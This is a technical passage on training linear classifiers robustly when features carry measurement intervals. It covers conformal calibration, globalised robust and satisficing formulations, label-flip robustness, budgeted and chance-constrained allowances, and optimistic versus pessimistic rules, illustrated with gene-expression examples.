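
### Learning the set from data

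Conformal prediction can provide such figures without assuming a distribution. It usually puts a set around a model's prediction, but the same calculation can choose ρ. Suppose a laboratory has measured n extra compounds twice, once in the usual way and once precisely enough to treat the result as the truth. Each compound's score is its largest error over all features, measured in half-widths. ρ is then the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 compounds and α = 5%, ρ is the 95th smallest score.

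If a new compound is exchangeable with the calibration compounds, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Its box therefore contains all its true values with probability at least 1 − α. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, stress that this probability is an average over new cases and may not hold for a particular kind of case.

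The guarantee also applies to only one compound at a time, whereas the bound on the training loss requires every training box to contain its compound's true values. At 95% coverage, about 10 of the 194 boxes could miss them. To cover all 194 with 95% probability using the Bonferroni correction, the laboratory would need at least 3,879 calibration compounds. Three replicates per compound provide none, because they don't include a precise reference value.

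The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives less. With 99 independent calibration compounds and a nominal coverage of 95%, about one calibration set in forty gives a true coverage below 90%. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee, in which the coverage reaches a chosen level with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration data.

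Calibrating each feature separately requires far more data than calibrating on the largest error across features. For joint 95% coverage of 8,565 genes, Bonferroni intervals need at least 171,299 calibration compounds to be finite, while the largest-error score needs 19. But if the features are on different scales, the largest-error score makes every interval as wide as the noisiest feature requires. Fan and Sesia rescale each coordinate using the same calibration data and still guarantee joint coverage, so they don't need a second data set. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) derives several nested regions from one calibration. Only its outer rectangle can serve as a certified box, because it has joint coverage of at least 1 − α, while the tighter inner rectangle has no guarantee.

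Other methods learn the shape of the set as well. *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (2025) looks for small regions that keep the coverage guarantee. But a small set can still extend in the direction that increases the loss most, so minimising volume is not quite the right aim for robust training. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) instead chooses the flat faces of the set to minimise the worst-case loss of the resulting decision. In its experiments, smaller sets did not consistently lead to lower worst-case losses.

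A set whose shape and size are both chosen on the same cases tends to be too small, so its coverage is not guaranteed. A tuned ρ carries no guarantee for much the same reason. Chen and colleagues therefore fix the shape on one data set and compute the size on another, which restores coverage of at least 1 − α for a new exchangeable case. Coverage came close to the nominal 90% with this second step and could fall short without it. The computation is still heavy, and even a box has 17,130 faces when there are 8,565 genes. On an energy-efficiency task, an exact solver proved its solution optimal within 30 minutes in 50 of 80 runs, and the other runs used an approximate gradient method.

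## What happens when the true noise exceeds the intervals?

Intervals with half-widths estimated from three replicates miss many of the true values, and even calibrated boxes miss some. The guarantee on the training loss no longer holds outside the boxes, but the loss grows at a limited rate as the values move farther out. That rate depends on the weights, and two classifiers with the same guarantee can have very different rates.

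### How fast the loss grows

Take a classifier (w, b) trained at scale ρ, and suppose the noise reaches a larger scale ρ′. The lowest margin of point i then falls by a further (ρ′ − ρ)σᵢᵀ|w|. Neither the hinge loss nor the logistic loss rises by more than the margin falls, so

worst-case loss at ρ′ ≤ worst-case loss at ρ + (ρ′ − ρ) Σᵢ σᵢᵀ|w|.

Real errors seldom exceed all their intervals by the same factor. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance by which the true value of feature j for point i lies outside its interval, with dᵢⱼ = 0 if it lies inside. Moving every stray value to the nearest end of its interval changes the margin of point i by at most Σⱼ dᵢⱼ|wⱼ|, and afterwards all the points are in their boxes. Hence

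true loss ≤ worst-case loss at ρ + Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ|wⱼ|.

An error of any size in a gene with zero weight has no effect. A classifier that uses 20 genes of the rat data can therefore be affected by errors in only 20 × 194 = 3,880 of the 1.66 million measurements.

The example with points (3, 1) and (−3, −1), half-widths (2, 0.2) and b = 0 shows how much the rates can differ. At ρ = 1, w = (1, 0) has a margin of 3 and an allowance of 2, while w = (0, 1.25) has a margin of 1.25 and an allowance of 0.25. Both have a lowest margin of exactly 1, so both have zero robust hinge loss. Beyond ρ = 1 they separate:

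| Scale of the true noise | Worst loss per point, w = (1, 0) | Worst loss per point, w = (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 |

The loss per point reaches 1 at the breakdown factors, 1.5 and 5. Training at ρ = 1 cannot distinguish the two classifiers, but a second linear programme selects (0, 1.25) by minimising Σᵢ σᵢᵀ|w| while holding the worst-case loss at its minimum.

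The number of training errors can change more abruptly than the loss. A point whose lowest margin at ρ is at least 1 stays on the correct side at least until ρ′ = ρ + 1/σᵢᵀ|w|, where the extra allowance reaches 1. But if many points have lowest margins just above zero, slightly more noise can push them all across the boundary.

### Leaving the box without losing the margin

With many features, the true point usually lies outside the box formed by its intervals, but this often does no harm. Suppose 100 features have independent normal noise, and each interval has a half-width of 1.96 standard deviations, so it contains its true value 95% of the time. The probability that all 100 intervals contain their true values is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the true point is outside its box 99.4% of the time.

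If each of the 100 features has a weight of 1 and noise with standard deviation s, the allowance is 100 × 1.96s = 196s. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of only √100 × s = 10s, because independent errors partly cancel, so the allowance is about 20 standard deviations. Even if the noise is not normal, the bound 1/(1 + κ²) from the minimax probability machine limits the chance that the margin falls by more than the allowance to 0.26%, as long as the errors average zero.

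For independent noise and half-widths of k standard deviations, the ratio of the allowance to the standard deviation of the score is

k Σⱼ sⱼ|wⱼ| / √(Σⱼ sⱼ²wⱼ²),

where sⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise in feature j. The ratio is largest, at k√n, when all n features contribute equally to the noise. It falls to k when only one feature has a nonzero weight, since there is then nothing to cancel. With k = 1.96, five equal features give 4.4 standard deviations and a single feature gives 1.96. Normal noise exceeds the latter in the harmful direction 2.5% of the time. Interval training often favours a few features, so sparse solutions give up much of the protection that the boxes seem to offer in high dimensions.

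### Errors that move together

Correlated errors have a similar effect. If the 100 features still have equal weights but every pair of errors has correlation r, the standard deviation of the score becomes s√(100 + 9,900r). The allowance falls from 19.6 standard deviations when r = 0 to 5.9 when r = 0.1 and 2.8 when r = 0.5. With perfect correlation it is 1.96, the same as for a single feature.

Whatever the correlations, the standard deviation of the score is at most Σⱼ sⱼ|wⱼ|. Half-widths of k standard deviations therefore always give an allowance of at least k standard deviations of the score. Correlation can also reduce the noise in the score. For example, if half the weights are +1 and half are −1, an error that raises all features equally cancels completely.

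The common example in gene expression is a batch effect, a shift shared by all samples that a laboratory processes together. Replicates from one batch do not reveal it. Suppose the instrument reads 0.5 too high one day, so the laboratory records 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 instead of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4. The standard deviation is still 0.3, and the interval at ρ = 1 runs from 1.3 to 1.9, which excludes the correct average of 1.1. If the laboratory ran all 36 fibrates that day, the errors do not average out across compounds either. The half-widths then have to include a separate estimate of the variation between batches.

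If the covariance matrix of the errors is known, an ellipsoid can replace the box. Its allowance can be set to √Ω standard deviations of the score, whatever the correlations and w. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) proves that a constraint protected in this way fails with probability at most 1/(1 + Ω). Lowering this bound to 5% requires Ω = 19, an allowance of about 4.4 standard deviations. The bound covers only one constraint, and so one training point. Three replicates are also far too few to estimate the covariance matrix. The paper also builds sets from simple limits on how far related parameters can differ, and these sets require less information.

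### Gross outliers

No sensible interval is wide enough to cover an error as large as a misplaced decimal point can cause. Chen and Paschalidis list several sources of such errors in medical data, including badly configured laboratory equipment and physicians who interpret the same variable differently. The bound above still applies, but dᵢⱼ can be enormous, which weakens the guarantee. The outlier also affects which classifier the training selects.

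In the example with eight compounds and one gene, suppose someone types 10 for the one negative compound whose value is 1. The mean of the negative class rises from −0.5 to 1.75, above the positive mean of 0.5, and logistic regression gives the gene a negative weight. The model then scores a compound at −1 as more likely to be positive than one at 1.

With half-widths of 1, no value of ρ restores the weight's positive sign. The weight stays negative until ρ = 1.25/2 = 0.625, where the average boxes of the two classes meet, and is zero from there on. An outlier on the correct side of the boundary is less damaging to the fit because it adds no hinge loss. But its whole box may then have zero loss even though the true value is on the wrong side.

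Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, describe a remedy from robust statistics, Huber's estimate of a mean, in which an observation beyond a threshold pulls no harder than one at the threshold. If a fraction ε of N observations is corrupt, the error in standard deviations is at most a constant times

√ε + √(log(2/δ)/N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. More data reduce the second term but not the first. The threshold also depends on ε, which is usually unknown. The ramp loss does something similar for classifiers, at the cost of convexity.

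### Wrong labels

A label is either right or wrong, so an interval can't describe its error. A wrong label reverses the sign of the margin. In a cancer trial, for example, the label may record whether a patient is in remission, which is partly a caregiver's judgement. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore allow for up to Γ wrong training labels and guard against whichever set of errors would do the most harm.

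For a given classifier, a point with margin m has a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − m) under its recorded label and max(0, 1 + m) under the opposite label. The adversary flips the Γ labels that raise the loss most, or fewer if some flips would lower it. This appears to require sorting the points, but the result has a simple form:

worst-case loss = min over q ≥ 0 of Γq + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ, 1 + mᵢ − q).

The number q is a penalty for each flip. For any q, the loss of a flipped point is at most its term in the sum plus q, and the loss of an unflipped point is at most its term. With at most Γ flips, the right-hand side is therefore never smaller than the left-hand side. The two sides are equal when q is the Γ-th largest increase in loss from a flip, or zero if that increase is negative.

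Training under this model is a linear programme:

minimise Γq + e₁ + … + e_N over (w, b, q, e), subject to q ≥ 0, eᵢ ≥ 0, eᵢ ≥ 1 − mᵢ and eᵢ ≥ 1 + mᵢ − q for every i.

This formulation needs one more variable and N more constraints than ordinary hinge-loss training. Bertsimas and colleagues give a formulation that is harder to solve, with 2N binary variables that force certain other variables to equal the two hinge losses of each point exactly. The binary variables are unnecessary because overstating either loss never lowers the objective. Adding the allowance ρσᵢᵀ|w| to the right-hand sides of the last two constraints covers boxes as well, and the problem is still a linear programme once w is split into its positive and negative parts.

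With the logistic loss, flipping a label raises the loss by

log(1 + eᵐ) − log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = m.

The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the sum of the Γ largest positive margins. Label robustness therefore penalises confidence, especially on the points with the largest margins. In the original eight-compound example, six points have margin w and two have margin −w, so each allowed flip adds w to the loss. The fitted weight is 1.10 with no flips and 0.51 with one. With two flips it is zero, because an adversary could relabel two of the six correctly classified compounds and leave the gene unrelated to the class.

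Bertsimas and colleagues compared the two kinds of robustness on artificial data with 25 points in each of two clusters and ten outliers with random labels. They drew 2,000 such data sets and tested each classifier on 10,000 clean points. The line that truly separates the clusters has an error of about 1.7%, so only error above that is avoidable.

| Protection | Test error, hinge loss | Test error, logistic loss |
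|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57% | 2.72% |
| Features | 2.52% | 2.70% |
| Labels | 2.40% | 2.45% |
| Both | 2.36% | 2.44% |

Protecting the features removed about 6% of the avoidable error for the hinge loss and 2% for the logistic loss, while protecting the labels removed 20% and 26%. The experiment's design favours label protection, since roughly half of the outliers have a label that contradicts the true line. Still, the results suggest that widening the boxes is a poor remedy for wrong labels.

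### Limiting the rate of growth

One can limit how fast performance worsens outside the intervals instead of widening them. *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006) motivates this with a communication network. Building the network to carry exceptional traffic with the usual short delays would cost too much, but dropping all the excess traffic would be unacceptable. A reasonable design keeps delays short for normal traffic and lets them grow in a controlled way when traffic exceeds the normal range.

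The comprehensive robust counterpart, which later work calls the globalised robust counterpart, treats the uncertainty set as the normal range of the data. A constraint must hold throughout this range, and outside it the violation may be at most α times the distance to the range. As α grows without limit, the counterpart becomes the ordinary robust problem.

For a linear classifier, the requirement on point i is

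yᵢ(wᵀz + b) ≥ 1 − eᵢ − α · dist(z, boxᵢ) for every z.

Let the distance be the largest overshoot in any feature (the ℓ∞ distance). The requirement then splits into two conditions:

- yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − eᵢ + ρσᵢᵀ|w|
- |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ≤ α

The two conditions are enough because no feature of a point z differs from that of the nearest point in the box by more than the distance between the two points. The margin at z is therefore lower by at most that distance times the ℓ1 norm of w. The cap is also necessary. If every feature moves outwards from the worst corner by the same amount, the margin falls by the ℓ1 norm of w for each unit of distance. If this norm exceeds α, the violation eventually exceeds the permitted limit, however far below the limit it was at the corner.

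So globalised training is the interval linear programme with a cap on the ℓ1 norm. This is another reason to combine a penalty with intervals, because the intervals cover the expected errors and the cap limits the damage from the rest.

The form of the cap depends on how one measures distance. With Euclidean distance, the cap limits the length of w. If distance is the sum of the overshoots, the cap limits the largest |wⱼ|, which favors classifiers that spread their weight over many features. In the two-point example, the unit of distance also affects which w is chosen. With distances in the original units, the smallest α that allows zero loss in the boxes is 1, which gives w = (1, 0). With distances in half-widths, the condition is σᵀ|w| ≤ α, and the smallest such α is 0.25, which gives w = (0, 1.25).

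Each answer is correct for the kind of overshoot it assumes. If the errors exceed their intervals by the same amount in every feature, say 0.5, then (1, 0) has a loss of 0.5 per point and (0, 1.25) has a loss of 0.625. If the errors exceed their intervals by the same proportion, (0, 1.25) is far better. An underestimated standard deviation is usually a proportional error, so half-widths are the more natural unit for measuring overshoot when the intervals come from replicates.

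Ben-Tal and colleagues also allow separate limits for different blocks of data. A laboratory could set a tight limit for genes with doubtful replicates and a loose one for genes that it measures reliably. The method can also exclude impossible deviations. If a measurement can exceed its interval only upwards, only negative weights count towards the limit for a positive point, because a higher value with a positive weight moves the point further towards the correct side.

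Slower growth in loss outside the box is not always an improvement. In the two-point example, the best classifier at α = 0.2 in half-widths is (0, 1), which has the same boundary as (0, 1.25) and therefore the same breakdown factor of 5. Its loss grows more slowly only because w is shorter, and it already has a loss of 0.2 per point at ρ = 1. Its worst-case loss is lower than that of (0, 1.25) only when the noise exceeds 5 half-widths, where both classifiers can misclassify the points. A cap is useful when it changes the direction of w, and the breakdown factor shows whether it has.

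*Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) applies the same idea to sets of probability distributions. It lets a constraint fail by an amount that depends on how far the true distribution is from an inner set. In its portfolio example, the solutions were less conservative than those that had to satisfy the constraint for every distribution in the set.

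### Choosing an acceptable loss

Globalised training still needs both a normal range and a rate α. Robust satisficing needs neither. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the user for an acceptable loss τ, somewhat above the lowest average loss attainable on the training data. The method then minimises a number k, the fragility, subject to

average loss under P − τ ≤ k × (distance from P to the training distribution)

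for every distribution P. Nobody has to decide how large the errors may be. Long and colleagues argue that a target for the loss is easier to choose than the radius of an uncertainty set, because it is in the same units as the objective.

The constraint lets the loss exceed τ for small errors, but it limits the excess for errors of every size. An ordinary robust problem with the same target would allow no excess inside its uncertainty set. One of their examples is a knapsack problem in which some items are worthless. If the capacity is enough for every set of weights in the uncertainty set, a robust solution may pack the worthless items too, since they do not affect its objective. The satisficing solution leaves them out because they could overload the knapsack if the weights turned out higher. The choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1.25) has the same structure.

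For the hinge loss, the satisficing problem turns out to be familiar. With exact labels, unbounded features and the Wasserstein distance of order 1, where the length of a move is its largest component, the worst average loss within distance ε is again the ordinary average loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. It stays below τ + kε for every ε exactly when the ordinary average loss is at most τ and the ℓ1 norm is at most k. The problem becomes

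minimise |w₁| + … + |wₙ| over (w, b), subject to (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)) ≤ τ.

This is ℓ1 regularisation with the constraint and the objective exchanged. If τ is above the minimum loss and w is not zero, the solution also minimises the average loss plus some multiple of the ℓ1 norm. More generally, Kurtz and van Parys show that under certain convexity conditions, at least one satisficing solution is also an ordinary robust solution for some radius. Their theorem assumes the cost is concave in the uncertain data. The hinge loss is not concave in the position of a point, but its average is linear in the distribution, and the same conclusion follows directly from the argument above.

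The target can still give finer control than a penalty. In the eight-compound example, the average hinge loss is 1 − w/2 for w between 0 and 1, and its minimum is 0.5 at w = 1. A penalty of ε|w| gives w = 1 when ε is below 0.5 and w = 0 when ε is above it. At ε = 0.5, every weight from 0 to 1 is optimal. A target of 0.6, which is 20% above the minimum, selects w = 0.8. But here too, every positive weight gives the same predictions, so the choice affects only the loss and its rate of growth.

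Long and colleagues suggest setting τ as a multiple of the minimum loss. This does not work when the data are separable, as the rat data almost certainly are, because the minimum hinge loss is zero and so is any multiple of it. The user then has to choose an absolute target.

Long and colleagues' probabilistic guarantee is also of little use for gene expression. For N samples, n ≥ 2 features and r up to 1, the probability that the true average loss exceeds τ + kr is at most c₁ exp(−c₂Nrⁿ), where c₁ and c₂ are unknown constants. With 8,565 features and r = 0.99, rⁿ is about 10⁻³⁷, so 194 samples give no meaningful bound. Long and colleagues themselves expect the bound to be loose. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) derives confidence intervals for the loss and shows that the fragility cannot exceed the loss's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change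 with the data.

If the laboratory partly trusts its intervals, it can combine them with a target. It then minimises the rate Σᵢ σᵢᵀ|w| subject to a limit on the worst-case loss at ρ, with the allowances inside each hinge. This is again a linear programme.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies satisficing to individual outcomes instead of averages. It sets a target loss τ and minimises κ, the most by which the loss can exceed τ per unit of a score for the prediction error. For a classifier, the score could be a compound's largest error, measured in interval half-widths. If calibration shows that this score is at most 2 for 95% of new compounds and at most 3 for 99%, their losses are at most τ + 2κ and τ + 3κ respectively. One classifier therefore has guarantees at several confidence levels, whereas a single box gives a guarantee at only one.

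### When the scale of the noise is unknown

Kurtz and van Parys compare a decision with the best one for each possible size γ of the uncertainty set. A classifier's adversarial regret at size γ is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could have at that size. Their method minimises the largest adversarial regret over a range of sizes. It needs only the range, not a probability for each size.

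In the eight-compound example with the logistic loss, suppose that the half-widths are 1 and the true scale may be anything from 0 to 0.5.

| Classifier | Adversarial regret at scale 0 | Adversarial regret at scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1.10, trained on exact data | 0 | 0.84 |
| w = 0, trained at ρ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 0 |
| w = 0.56, smallest largest regret | 0.23 | 0.23 |

These are total losses over the eight compounds. The lowest possible worst-case loss rises from 4.50 to 5.55 over the range, and the compromise is never more than about 0.23 above this minimum. With only one gene, interval training at ρ ≈ 0.28 gives the same weight. In general, the method can give a solution that no single scale produces, as it does in Kurtz and van Parys's example of locating a service hub.

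The guarantee holds only for the range of scales the user specifies, and the best achievable regret may be large. In the two-point example, the classifier (0, 5) has zero loss, and so no regret, at every scale up to 4. If the range extends to 5, where the boxes touch, every classifier has regret arbitrarily close to 1 per point, or higher, at some scales in the range. At each scale just below 5, a classifier with a large enough weight has zero loss, but no single weight is large enough for all those scales.

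For the hinge loss, the computation is manageable on a grid of scales. With 20 values of ρ, one solves 20 interval linear programmes to find the lowest worst-case loss at each value, then one larger linear programme to minimise the largest gap. For the rat data, the larger programme has about 21,000 variables and 3,900 constraints, which is about a fifth more variables and twenty times as many constraints as a single interval programme.

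## Is it too pessimistic to assume the worst in every box at once?

The worst-case loss assumes that every feature of every training point errs by its full permitted amount in the harmful direction. Xu and colleagues object that a set which lets all the points do this at the same time leads to overly conservative classifiers. They call such a set "box-type", meaning that it is a product of separate sets, one for each point. The separate sets need not be hyperrectangles, so a set that lets each point move anywhere within its own ball is also box-type.

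### Bad luck in every point

Suppose noise shifts the margin of each of the 194 compounds in the rat data independently and uniformly by between −A and A, and that every margin is low enough for the hinge loss to change by the same amount as the margin. In the worst case, the noise adds 194A to the total loss. But the standard deviation of the total is only A√(194/3), or about 8A, so with 95% probability the noise adds less than about 13.2A.

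Setting a 95% limit for each compound separately hardly helps, because each limit is 0.9A and they add up to 175A. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier probabilistic classifiers for this reason: they control the loss of every point when the total may be what matters. Xu and colleagues would rather minimise the level that the total loss stays below with a chosen probability. That problem is generally intractable, so they approximate it by simulating the noise to find a number c that exceeds the total size of the disturbances with the chosen probability. They then use c as the coefficient of an ordinary norm penalty. Someone with a probability distribution for the total disturbance can instead use its mean, which is 6 if the total is equally likely to be 2 or 10.

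With thousands of features, this approximation loses its advantage, because the budget rules out bad luck in every point at once but still lets all the errors within a point push the classifier's score in the wrong direction. If all half-widths are 1 and the errors are uniform, the largest of the 8,565 errors in a compound averages 0.9999. When size means the largest component, the total over 194 compounds is therefore almost exactly 194, and the result is the ℓ1 bound on the interval worst case, which is never lower than the worst case itself. Euclidean length does no better for sparse classifiers. A typical error vector has length 53, so the penalty per compound is 53 times the length of w, while the box allowance of a classifier with 20 genes is at most 4.5 times that length.

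The usual defence of product sets is that errors in different points can also have a common cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument that affects every compound it measures. A constant offset doesn't support this defence, because it can't lower every margin at once. If it raises every score by d, the 158 other compounds each lose d of margin and the 36 fibrates each gain d. As long as no margin exceeds 1 before or after the shift, the total hinge loss rises by 122d, and if the two classes have equal total weight, the effects cancel. Fibrates with margins already above 1 don't reduce the loss any further, but the total still rises by at most 158d, compared with up to 194d if every margin fell by d.

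Every margin falls only if the error pushes the classes towards each other. An instrument that understates all responses by 20% has this effect if the classes lie on opposite sides of zero. A laboratory that runs the fibrates one day and the other compounds the next, with opposite offsets, has the same effect. The product set is not too pessimistic in these cases. Xu and colleagues note that plain norm regularisation often performs better than a product-set classifier when the noise is neutral, and cite experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert.

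### The pull of the widest boxes

Another objection is that a wide box gives a point more influence on the classifier by lowering its worst-case margin. With the logistic loss, a point's influence is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label at the worst corner of the box. For a point with a margin of 2, this probability is 0.12 if the point is exact, 0.5 if the box lowers the margin by 2, and 0.88, more than seven times the exact point's value, if the box lowers it by 4.

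In an example with one gene, three positive compounds have a recorded value of 1 and three negative ones have a recorded value of −1. All the values are exact except that of one positive compound, which has a half-width of 1.5 and so could be as low as −0.5. The maximum-margin boundary for the recorded values is at 0. Robust training at ρ = 1 can reach zero hinge loss, for instance with w = 4 and b = 3, but only if the boundary lies between −1 and −0.5. The least precisely measured compound has moved the boundary, and adding a hundred exact positive compounds at 1 would not move it back. Someone averaging measurements would instead give the least precise value the least weight.

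If the compound does lie at −0.5, the new boundary is the right one, and the shift is the trade-off for guaranteeing every training point. A user who cares more about typical compounds can multiply the doubtful point's loss by a small weight v. The weight alone changes nothing here, because the boundary at −0.75 has zero robust loss whatever v is. With a small penalty λ|w| as well, the objective is λ + 1.5v for the boundary at 0 and 4λ for the one at −0.75, so the boundary stays at 0 as long as v is below 2λ.

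### Letting only some features go wrong

Within a single training point, the worst case occurs only if thousands of errors all take their extreme values at once. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) makes the degree of conservatism adjustable. Its model, applied to a training point, limits each error to one half-width of its interval and the sum of the errors' sizes, measured in half-widths, to Γ. When Γ is a whole number, the worst case under these limits puts the Γ most damaging features at their bounds, so the allowance is the sum of the Γ largest terms ρσⱼ|wⱼ| instead of all n.

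For the compound at (1.1, −0.4) with w = (2, −1), the two terms are 0.6 and 0.1. With Γ = 1 the allowance falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the lowest margin rises from −0.1 to 0.

To keep the problem linear, write the allowance as

min over z ≥ 0 of Γz + Σⱼ max(0, ρσⱼ|wⱼ| − z).

No choice of z makes this smaller than the sum of the Γ largest terms, and setting z to the Γ-th largest term attains it. With w = p − q as before, training becomes

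minimise e₁ + … + e_N, subject to

- yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − eᵢ + Γzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ for every i
- zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ ρσᵢⱼ(pⱼ + qⱼ) for every i and j
- p, q, e, z and v ≥ 0.

Chen and colleagues give the same conversion for a general linear constraint, but it makes the programme much larger. The rat data require one vᵢⱼ for each measurement, which brings the programme to about 1.68 million variables, 97 times as many as the plain interval version. If all compounds share the same half-widths, a single z and one vⱼ per gene are enough.

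A budget of this kind makes sense if a few probes fail in each sample and nobody knows which. It does not resolve the objection about simultaneous bad luck, because each point has its own budget and the uncertainty set is still a product over the points.

### Requiring success only with high probability

Under a chance constraint, each point must meet its margin requirement with probability at least 1 − ε, instead of everywhere in its box. This needs some assumption about the noise. Suppose the errors uⱼ in a point's features are independent, have mean zero and stay within ±ρσⱼ. Let cⱼ = ρσⱼ|wⱼ| be the most that feature j can reduce the margin, and let D be the total reduction.

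For any s > 0, the drop exceeds A only if e^(sD) exceeds e^(sA), so the probability is at most the mean of e^(sD) divided by e^(sA). Independence turns the mean of e^(sD) into a product with one factor per feature. The exponential function is convex, so each factor is largest when the error is at either end of its interval with probability ½. The factor is then (e^(scⱼ) + e^(−scⱼ))/2, which is at most e^(s²cⱼ²/2). Hence

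P(D > A) ≤ exp( −sA + s²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/2 ).

The bound is lowest at s = A/(c₁² + … + cₙ²), where it equals exp(−A²/(2(c₁² + … + cₙ²))). This is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting it equal to ε gives the new allowance:

A = ρ√(2 ln(1/ε)) · √(σ₁²w₁² + … + σₙ²wₙ²).

The Euclidean length of the weighted vector replaces the sum σᵀ|w|, so training becomes a second-order cone programme. With 100 features that each contribute 1 and ε = 0.05, the allowance falls from 100 to 24.5.

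Reducing the allowance can determine whether there is a usable classifier. Consider 100 genes whose class means differ by 1, with errors of up to 1 in each gene. Interval training gives every gene zero weight. But with equal weights of 1, a compound at its class mean has a margin of 50, which stays positive after subtracting the reduced allowance of 24.5 but not after subtracting the full allowance of 100.

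With few features (up to five, if they are equal), the box allowance is smaller than Hoeffding's. For a single feature, Hoeffding's allowance is 2.45 times the half-width, although the error cannot exceed one half-width. One can combine the advantages of both by splitting w into two parts and using the box allowance for one and Hoeffding's for the other, with the solver choosing the split. The error from the first part never exceeds its allowance, and the error from the second does so with probability at most ε, so the guarantee still holds.

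The probability applies to each point separately. Setting ε = 0.05/194 is enough for all 194 compounds to meet their requirements simultaneously with 95% probability. This raises the allowance in the example from 24.5 to 40.7, still well under half of what the box requires.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a way to choose Γ. If the drop exceeds the sum of the Γ largest terms, then some weighted sum of the errors, measured in half-widths and with no weight above 1, must exceed Γ. The probability of that is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). Setting this bound equal to ε = 0.05 gives Γ = 24.5 for 100 features and about 226.5 for 8,565. If a classifier uses 226 genes or fewer, the larger budget still allows every error to take its worst value at once. It would be enough for n to count only the genes with nonzero weight, but nobody knows their number before training.

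Bernstein's method starts from the same exponential step and puts more information into it. Bhadra, Nath and colleagues, in *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information*, use the interval and the mean of each uncertain value, and the mean need not be the midpoint. Take an impurity below a detection limit of 1, so that its interval runs from 0 to 1, and suppose its mean is 0.1. The mean is then 0.8 half-widths below the midpoint. The margin is computed at the mean, and the half-width in the formula is multiplied by

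√( 2μ / ln((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)) ), with μ = 0.8,

which is 0.85. This is the smallest factor for which the exponential bound still holds. The result is again a second-order cone programme.

Information about the variance helps more. *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization* (2011), a fuller treatment by the same four researchers, compares Bernstein bounds with the Chebyshev bounds of earlier chance-constrained classifiers. For 100 features, each with half-width 1 and weight 1, the allowances at ε = 0.05 are as follows.

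| What one knows about the errors | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Bounds only | 100 |
| Bounds, mean zero, independence (Hoeffding) | 24.5 |
| Mean zero, no correlation, standard deviation 0.2 (Chebyshev) | 8.7 |
| Bounds, mean zero, independence, standard deviation 0.2 (Bernstein) | 6.0 |

Most of the saving depends on the errors being independent, or at least uncorrelated, and it disappears when they share a cause. A standard deviation from three replicates is also too uncertain to be much use in the last two rows.

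### Assuming the best

One can also choose the classifier whose loss is smallest for the most favourable values in the boxes. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, defends this optimistic rule for sets that describe incomplete knowledge of a single true value, as distinct from sets that are themselves the thing observed, such as the range of temperatures in a day. The learner then fits the model and estimates the true data at the same time. If most compounds follow a clear pattern, it is reasonable to guess that an imprecisely measured one follows it too. Hüllermeier and Cheng (2015) apply the idea to training examples whose outcome is known only to be one of a set of candidates.

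In the example with three compounds per class, a boundary at 0 is one of the solutions under the optimistic rule, because the vague compound may well lie at 1. Under this rule, a wider box makes a point's constraint easier to satisfy, so the least reliable points no longer have the most influence on the boundary.

If a linear classifier assumes the best point in each box instead of the worst, the allowance for noise changes sign. The margin becomes y(wᵀx + b) + ρσᵀ|w|, so a noisier feature can add more to it. Suppose a gene's reading is 0 ± 1 for every compound and therefore contains no information about the class. With w = 1, the rule moves the readings to 1 for positive compounds and −1 for negative ones, which gives zero hinge loss. With w = −1, it moves them the opposite way and the loss is also zero. With 8,565 genes, there will be many opportunities to fit noise like this. The training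 problem is also no longer convex.

Dubois's *On various ways of tackling incomplete information in statistics* relates this disambiguation to data reconciliation, in which engineers adjust conflicting measurements until they satisfy known equations, such as the balance of material flowing in and out of a plant. Disambiguation is more difficult because the engineers know that their equations hold, whereas a classifier is still a guess when it is first used to correct the data.

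### Between the best and the worst

Utkin and Coolen (2011), in *Interval-valued regression and classification models in the framework of machine learning*, derive both rules from imprecise probability, which works with a set of distributions instead of a single one. The intervals give lower and upper bounds on the cumulative distribution of the classifier's score, and the set contains every distribution between them. The pessimistic strategy minimises the largest expected loss over this set, and the optimistic strategy minimises the smallest.

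For classification, their pessimistic strategy amounts to interval training, with each class's average worst-case loss multiplied by the class's prior probability. So a more general theory of uncertainty does not by itself make the answer less cautious. Their linear programme has one constraint for every corner of every box, and the allowance reduces this to one per point.

Utkin and Coolen also allow intervals from minus to plus infinity for missing values. The pessimistic rule must then give a feature with such an interval zero weight. The optimistic rule has the opposite defect, since it can fit that data point perfectly by giving the feature any nonzero weight.

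The eight compounds with one gene from the earlier sections show how far apart the rules can be. With half-widths of 1 and ρ = 0.5, the total logistic losses are:

| Classifier | Best values in the boxes | Recorded values | Worst values in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
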